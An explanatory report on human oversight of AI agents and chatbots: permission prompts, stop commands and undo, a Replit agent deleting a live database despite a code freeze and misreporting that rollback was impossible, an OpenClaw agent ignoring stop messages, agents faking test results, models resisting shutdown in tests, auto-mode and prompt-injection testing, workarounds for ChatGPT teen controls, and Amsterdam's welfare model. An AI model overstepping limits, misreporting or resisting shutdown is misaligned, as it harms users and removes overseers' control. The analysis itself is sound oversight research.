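The numbers below are invented, except that the careless reader's 5% matches the rate for Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

| | Prompts for all 1,000 | Prompts for the 20 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmful action triggers a prompt (r) | 100% | 90% |
| Chance that the user refuses it (c) | 5% | 80% |
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 2 | 0.1 | 1.44 |
| Time per prompt | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
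| Total time | 83 minutes | 20 minutes |

The shorter list stops over 14 times as many harmful actions in a quarter of the time, but this depends on the ranking. If the software chose its 20 actions at random, r would be only 2%, and the user would stop 0.03 harmful actions, fewer than the careless reader stops. With c at 80%, the shorter list is better as long as r is above 6.25%. That is probably easy to achieve against ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who knows how the ranking works will try to make a theft look like routine maintenance.

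*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through modelling, without human subjects. It finds that a guard that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer can do worse than one that refers five. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

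### The record, the stop command and the undo button

A visible record lets the user find damage that got past the limits and prompts. A tester can measure its value by planting unwanted changes and recording how many users find them and how quickly. In the reports that recorded whether and when users noticed harm, Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed it immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm must be higher, because people don't report what they haven't noticed.

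The record has to come from a source other than the agent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results.

Interruption lets the user stop an agent when something goes wrong that no rule or approval prompt covers. A natural way to test it is to measure how long the agent keeps acting after the stop command and record what it does in that time.

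Anthropic found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% by their 750th session. They also interrupt more turns (single stretches of work by the agent), with the share rising from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

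That may be right, but the figures don't show that people step in soon enough. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, so most were probably not emergency stops. Users also have to be watching to step in, and they may leave during a long turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

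In some laboratory tests, models have not complied with an instruction to shut down, which is a good reason for a stop command to act directly on the software that runs the model.

When every other safeguard has failed, users can still limit the damage by undoing the agent's actions, so it matters what share of those actions can be undone. Anthropic had Claude assess a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but it had limited information about the customers' systems. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40% described unrecoverable harm and another 29% described harm that took substantial effort to recover from.

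Both figures can be right, because most agent actions are harmless, while the reports cover what went wrong. At 0.8%, a task with 1,000 actions would include about eight that nobody could undo, and a person could read eight prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less attention from the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. But staging works only for changes to files, so it cannot undo the leak of a password.

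### Replit: a code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. Although he had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

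SaaStr's first-hand account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze failed because it existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent still had full access to the live data. The test and customer versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

Lemkin then nearly missed a control that worked, because the agent wrongly told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that no rollback was possible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data. A rollback feature is of little use if users can learn about it only from the agent and the agent is wrong about it.

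Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025). Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and restricted the agent to test databases by default. It also added one-click restoration, gave the agent access to the documentation and introduced a mode for planning without making changes. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the model ignores every instruction. SaaStr didn't think the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

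### OpenClaw: stop messages that did not stop it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. It ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she gave it orders from her phone. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

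In a screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear the inbox. Yue ran to the Mac mini and, according to Tom's Hardware, killed the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

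The approval requirement failed first, because it was only an instruction in the conversation. The stop command failed next: going by the message times, the agent kept working for roughly two minutes after Yue first told it not to, and it would have continued longer if she had been out. The agent stopped when she ended the program at the computer.

OpenClaw changed the stop command within days. In version 2026.2.24, the software itself stops the agent when the user sends a phrase such as "stop openclaw" or "do not do that", in several languages and with any number of exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my emails" would presumably still reach the model as an ordinary message. A stop button in the phone app would not depend on wording. The new phrases also do not prevent instructions from being lost in compaction.

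OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version state that some interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but anyone who restarts a computer to stop an agent needs to be sure that the agent won't resume its task. A maker could test that in an afternoon.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and AI built into some products that already have safety rules.

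The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
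- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter for agents. Suppose an agent is moving a patient's hospital appointment. If somebody stops it after it has cancelled the old slot but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. A good test of the stop button would therefore involve pressing it partway through tasks and checking what has been left undone. Article 14 does not say how quickly a system must stop.

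The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending law of July 2026, summarised by Cooley, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so the high-risk duties apply only to agents that count as high-risk. A tool that tidies an inbox or writes a small company's app probably would not. Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, so adding a human approver would not exempt a high-risk agent from these duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk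 agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

### Should software approve the actions instead?

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in "auto mode", unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. If that model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

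The case for auto mode is strong when compared with how people behave now. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, because the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off. Gomes and McPeak, whose employer makes the rival agent Cursor, argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that asking users for approval too often is itself a safety problem.

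Both companies sell agents, and customers value an agent more if it rarely stops to ask. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

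Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the upper bound is closer to 4%. The newest models let through only 0.09% of attacks even without auto mode, so the result is mostly evidence about the models rather than about auto mode.

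A clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than an action that would help with the task but that the user never agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real examples of such actions, which engineers collected from the company's own staff. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The engineers called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

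When one model reviews everybody's agents, it also misses the same dangers in every project. A tired programmer who approves the wrong command harms one project, but an attacker who finds a command that the model always accepts can use it against thousands.

The outcome also depends on what users decide after the check. In another arm of Yan's study, an AI reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them.

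On balance, the evidence favours automatic checks for routine work, with a few careful approval prompts for actions that nobody can undo. It also supports Anthropic's advice that lawmakers should not require approval of every action, and should instead ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. A maker who wants to be judged by that standard should have to publish stopping times and undo rates, because a count of interruptions doesn't show whether the interruptions worked.

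### People who never see the prompt

All of these controls belong to the user, but many of the people an agent can harm are not users. In Yan's study, 23 participants had set rules that made the assistant ask them before reading private messages, and 17 of them said yes. The friends who had written the messages had no say, and neither did the executives whose records were in Lemkin's database.

Users sometimes can't tell that an agent's action could affect someone else. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. Auto mode's rules are meant to block actions based on such guesses.

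Approvals, permissions and the power to stop an agent offer less protection when the user intends the harm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists scams among the dangers of autonomous agents and notes that accountability becomes harder to trace. A scammer's agent may defraud people while obeying every limit, asking its owner's permission before each message and stopping when told to. The user can also switch off auto mode, which removes even its strictest rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside a company.

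Protection for people other than the user has to come from parties that the user doesn't control. The agent's maker can make it refuse some tasks whatever the user wants, an email provider can limit how many messages an account sends, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. These companies also need a way to hear from the people affected. A useful measure would be how long an agent keeps sending messages after a stranger complains, but the stranger needs to be able to find out whose agent it is before they can complain.

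## Chatbots and teenagers: parental controls, outside tests and lawsuits

When a chatbot's user is 14, the teenager, a parent and the company share control over it, and they may want different things. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a good case because so many children use it. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned it in a 2026 survey, far more than any other chatbot. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families.

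OpenAI has offered parental controls since September 2025 and began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools that switches on when users say they are 13 to 17 or software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI promises "stronger built-in safety protections" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

### Who holds each control

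Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link their separate ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent can then change settings that the teenager can't, but cannot read the teenager's conversations.

| Control | Who holds it | How a teenager can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | Parent and teenager, who must both agree | End the link, which notifies the parent |
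| Limits on sensitive content | OpenAI turns them on; a linked parent may be able to relax them | Register as an adult |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Parent, who has to set them | Change the time zone on the device |
| Study hours, when new chats start with tutoring | Parent or teenager | Delete "@study" from the message |
| Alerts about a possible crisis | OpenAI decides when to send one to a linked parent | End the link |
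| Age prediction | OpenAI | Register as an adult and go undetected |

The Institute's testers found the time-zone and "@study" tricks. Consumer Reports describes simpler ways around the controls, such as opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in.

The public doesn't know how many families have linked their accounts. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed this among the missing figures on launch day, along with how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send one, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. Torney and Radesky doubt that most families will use parental controls, based on their experience with social media. In October the Institute still found no published safety data for individual features.

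In *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company wanted the teen version to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". This aim is sensible if few parents link accounts, but the default protections work only when OpenAI knows that the user is a teenager.

OpenAI doesn't routinely verify ages. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that software estimates them from signals such as conversation topics, times of use and how long the account has existed. The Institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers in about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing puberty, summer camp and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The prediction might have changed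 after more than a week, but there is little need to predict the age of a user who has already stated it.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the software has also mistaken some adults for teenagers and put them in the teen version, and they have to confirm their age to leave.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same rates would mean about 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week. The estimates cover all ages and don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any service that large has many users in crisis. OpenAI also warns that such rare conversations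 are hard to count.

Alerting the right parents is harder because few teenagers discuss suicide in any given week. OpenAI's software flags worrying messages, and a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, discuss suicide in a given week. Software that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would send the reviewers 1,350 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more teenagers in danger. Parents can't tell how OpenAI has balanced these two errors unless it publishes both rates.

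OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, using a second AI model to grade whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the policies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

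Some of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. If two equally good models each fail at random in one conversation out of ten, and testers keep only the conversations that the first model failed, the first scores 0% on them and the second about 90%. Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies, so small differences in these scores may mean little.

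A good average can also hide failures in long conversations. Suppose testers grade 9,000 replies from short chats and 1,000 from ten long chats of 100 replies each. If all the short-chat replies are fine and a tenth of the long-chat replies are dangerous, the overall score is still 99%, yet all ten users in the long chats may have received dangerous advice. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations. In October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

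The latest results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that began replacing ChatGPT's previous default on 6 August. In one test, simulated users tried to draw out bad answers over many turns. The share of acceptable replies on self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the main new one, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments. But by its own earlier estimate, only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so an experiment with a million messages would include about 500 such messages and could easily miss a small increase.

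OpenAI also published its first scores against its standards for under-18s. The scores were 98.7% on self-harm and 80.8% on eating disorders. The tests use deliberately hard cases and leave out ChatGPT's additional filters, so the scores don't show how often teenagers get bad answers in ordinary use.

### Tests with teenage accounts

The Institute instead tested whether ChatGPT sent a teenager in crisis to someone who could help. A kind reply that contains nothing dangerous but doesn't mention a hotline or a doctor could pass OpenAI's test and fail the Institute's. This is how OpenAI can report 98.7% on self-harm while the Institute rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

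The Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it, mostly on accounts registered to teenagers. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. After the launch, ChatGPT provided a crisis resource for 74% of those 201 prompts, far below the 95% that the Institute requires. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 80%.

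It is less clear that the teen version made things worse. The share of replies with any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%, which could easily be chance. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but OpenAI had started replacing the default model in the middle of the Institute's first round, so the new model may have caused the drop, not the teen features. The Institute acknowledges that it can't separate the two. It also didn't measure how often its graders agreed.

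Other results were better. ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of cases, up from 87%, and it consistently refused sexual role-play. The clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound. But for the same prompts, the advice had become harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade level.

To test the alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in explicit terms, for between under five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. With 12 accounts, the calculation behind the rule of three would put the chance of an alert below 22%.

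OpenAI then told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to a help page. Some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. If only six had, the upper limit would be 39%, so most such conversations would still go unreported. The true uncertainty is larger because the testers used only four invented teenagers. A parent who set up the controls in response to a crisis that evening could not have known about the delay.

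The Institute's longer tests produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The Institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, but if it is true, a teenager with no history of such conversations might send a crisis-level message without triggering an alert.

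OpenAI disputes the assessment and says the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). Common Sense Media, which did the testing, had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, so it was not obviously hostile to the product.

In 2025 a watchdog group had researchers pose as vulnerable 13-year-olds. Ortutay reports that ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The Institute's testers generally did not get this kind of help in 2026, which looks like progress, although the prompts were different.

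Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, also used a simulated teenage account and found weak age checks and delays before the controls took effect. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford Medicine laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed signs of other mental health conditions. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, looked beyond the best-known chatbots and reports that models on average failed nearly half of the scenarios, which covered 25 kinds of risk.

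Peer-reviewed studies take longer, so they tend to describe models that companies have already replaced. In *JMIR Mental Health* in 2025, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark reported that he had posed as troubled teenagers with ten therapy and companion bots, and that they endorsed harmful proposals in 19 of 60 cases. The same year, in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues reported asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The study did not involve teenage accounts, so it provides little evidence about the controls OpenAI has added for teenagers.

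### What the states allege

The Institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them, but it could not force the company to do so, as a court could. In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts.

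Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. The states still have to prove these allegations.

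OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry". OpenAI has a point about its rivals, since a teenager who finds ChatGPT too strict can open another chatbot in seconds. But being safer than a competitor doesn't make a product safe or answer the charge of misleading parents.

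All eight suits rely on consumer-protection law, which generally lets a state act against deceptive claims without proving that the product caused a particular death. Causation would be very hard to prove when a teenager had many troubles at once. The exact wording of a company's promises therefore matters. OpenAI tells parents that they may receive alerts "in limited high-risk situations". The phrase is vague enough that a missed alert doesn't clearly contradict it, yet many parents would probably take it to cover a child who asks for help planning a suicide.

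Lawsuits can also produce evidence that outside testers can't get. A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show how many alerts its reviewers rejected or how often age prediction fails. If the company settles first, the public may never see those records. Settlements can be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety.

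The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, can demand documents without suing first. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. A subpoena is a demand for information, so it doesn't mean the FTC has found any wrongdoing.

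### California's companion chatbot law

California has set some rules in advance instead of relying only on lawsuits. Its law SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Companies that run them must publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take measures against sexually explicit content, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People injured when a company breaks these rules can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

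Testers can easily check whether a break reminder appears. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the Institute's testers saw two reminders, each in a single chat with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions divided among several chats. The testers were in the San Francisco Bay Area, but their results don't establish that OpenAI broke the law. A court would have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and whether several chats in a row count as one continuing interaction.

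The word "knows" could cause more trouble, because a company that has duties only towards users it knows to be minors has less reason to find out how old its users are. The accounts that the Institute registered to 19-year-olds raise a related problem, since the software produced replies suited to a 13-year-old without turning on the protections for that age.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users were in crisis, because the chatbot got better at noticing them, or because it had started giving hotlines to people who didn't need them. The Institute ran 30 prompts about attention disorders that did not call for a crisis resource, and ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. The number also leaves out people who needed a referral and did not get one.

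An independent audit could measure that. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure that included independent child-safety audits, with results sent to the state's attorney general. In its October assessment, the Institute asks OpenAI to give outside evaluators access before and after each release, and to share data and the results of its own tests. OpenAI could agree to this without waiting for a law, as Anthropic did when it let METR review its risk report. Audit laws for frontier developers would not be enough, because they mainly cover catastrophes.

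### Protection against privacy

Parents have a strong case for being told when a child is in danger. They can remove dangerous objects from the house, call a doctor or stay in the room, none of which a chatbot can do. Therapists who treat teenagers keep most things private but break confidentiality when a life is at risk. In the Institute's tests, some AI mental health apps made for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures.

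Privacy can also keep teenagers safe. A teenager who expects a chatbot to report her may stop asking it for help and not turn to anyone else. The parent may also be the danger. Amara, one of the Institute's invented teenagers, was 14, lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Her account was linked to a parent's, and the testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure. For a real girl in her position, an alert to her father could be worse than no alert, while an alert to a school counsellor might save her life.

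OpenAI compromises by hiding the conversations from parents, limiting what an alert contains and letting the teenager unlink the accounts. Its principles for under-18s, as OpenAI summarises them, put safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", but also rule out condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults. This balance seems reasonable on paper, but in one conversation on a linked account with alerts available, ChatGPT told the supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents. Teenagers can't sensibly decide what to reveal if the chatbot misinforms them about whether their parents may be alerted.

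Better age checks would somewhat reduce adults' privacy. Depending on the country, adults who want to leave the teen version may have to give a verification company a live selfie, an identity document or both. The company deletes the documents within a week, and OpenAI doesn't receive them. With a billion users, wrongly classifying 1% of them would affect ten million people. OpenAI has called its age checks a "privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy trade-off, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. How worthwhile the trade-off is depends on how many teenagers the system identifies, and the results of the Institute's week of testing are not encouraging.

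### How to find out whether the controls reduce harm

None of these tests measured whether fewer teenagers came to harm. Comparing families who use the controls with those who don't would not show whether the controls reduce harm. Parents who link accounts probably also watch their children more closely in other ways, so their children might do better even if the controls did nothing.

Researchers could instead help a randomly chosen group of families set up the controls, then follow both these families and the others for a year. Suppose 40% of the families who get help link their accounts, compared with 10% of the others, and 4.7% of the teenagers in the first group harm themselves, compared with 5% in the second. The rate of self-harm is 0.3 percentage points lower in the first group, but only 30% of the families in that group linked their accounts because of the help. Dividing 0.3 by 0.30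 gives a reduction of one percentage point among those families. This assumes that the help did not reduce self-harm in any other way, such as by prompting parents to talk with their teenagers.

The trial would need about 80,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Few universities could recruit that many, but OpenAI could approximate this design by giving each new protection to randomly chosen accounts a few months early. It already runs randomised comparisons. During one test conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the supposed teenager which of two replies was better.

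The researchers would have to measure harm outside ChatGPT, using questionnaires and, with consent, health records. If a teenager reacted to the controls by moving to another chatbot, OpenAI's data would show one fewer crisis even if the teenager was still in crisis. The researchers should also check whether teenagers stopped seeking help and what their parents did after an alert, since an alert also causes harm if it leads a parent to beat their child.

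The alerts themselves would be much easier to test. Clinicians could write varied crisis conversations, and testers could run them on accounts that had been linked for well over three hours and contained months of ordinary homework questions. If 60 conversations in a row each triggered an alert promptly, this would show, by the rule of three, that the system misses fewer than about 5% of conversations like these. The testers would also need to run conversations that are sad but not dangerous, to count false alarms.

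## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and the council of benefit recipients

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Unlike a teenager who can switch to another chatbot if they dislike ChatGPT's rules, someone who needs welfare in Amsterdam can apply only to that city. The city asked a council that included benefit recipients for advice, and the council told it to stop. The city continued for another 20 months, until it found that it could not show the model was fair.

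Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after the childcare benefits scandal. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) partly blames a discriminatory algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud.

Amsterdam was unusually open about its model, giving the code and documents to MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis. Because of privacy law, the journalists could not see individual applicants' data, so the city ran their tests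 and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### How the model worked

A caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Smart Check would take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients may have to repay money they should not have received.

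The model could not reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes one employee checking each flag, a second investigating and a third making the final decision. But an investigation can delay money that someone needs for rent, even if the application is eventually approved.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. But leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment. If migrants have moved house more often, for example, a model that counts addresses may give them higher scores.

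The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates a contribution from each input and adds them up. It flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. Staff can see which facts raised an applicant's score, which makes the score easier to dispute, but those facts may still be a bad reason to investigate someone.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged migrants' mistakes more harshly than other people's, the model could learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work.

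### Which errors should be equal?

Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

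The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would affect each group equally. This was defensible, but it left other inequalities in place.

For example, suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, with serious errors in 40 applications from A and 20 from B. The model catches three quarters of the errors in each group, 30 in A and 15 in B. It also wrongly flags ten people in each group, or 10% of applicants, so it is perfectly fair by the city's measure.

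But the ten people wrongly flagged in A come from 60 applicants without errors, and the ten in B from 80. An applicant without errors therefore has a 16.7% chance of being flagged in A and a 12.5% chance in B. The share of flags that are wrong, however, is lower in A (10 of 40, or 25%) than in B (10 of 25, or 40%). To bring B's share down to 25%, the city would have to cut B's wrong flags from ten to five, and people in A would then face twice as many needless investigations as people in B.

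The city could make flags equally reliable in both groups, and keep ten wrong flags in each, by catching only 15 of the 40 errors in A. It would then miss the other 25, and applicants in A who made no errors would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in the other group. As long as the groups differ in how often they make errors and the model wrongly flags anyone, the second and third measures in the table cannot both be equal across the groups. A law that requires bias audits, as New York City's does for hiring software, therefore has to specify what the auditor should measure.

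### The repair and the live pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The team also measured bias among the city's caseworkers, which few developers of such systems do.

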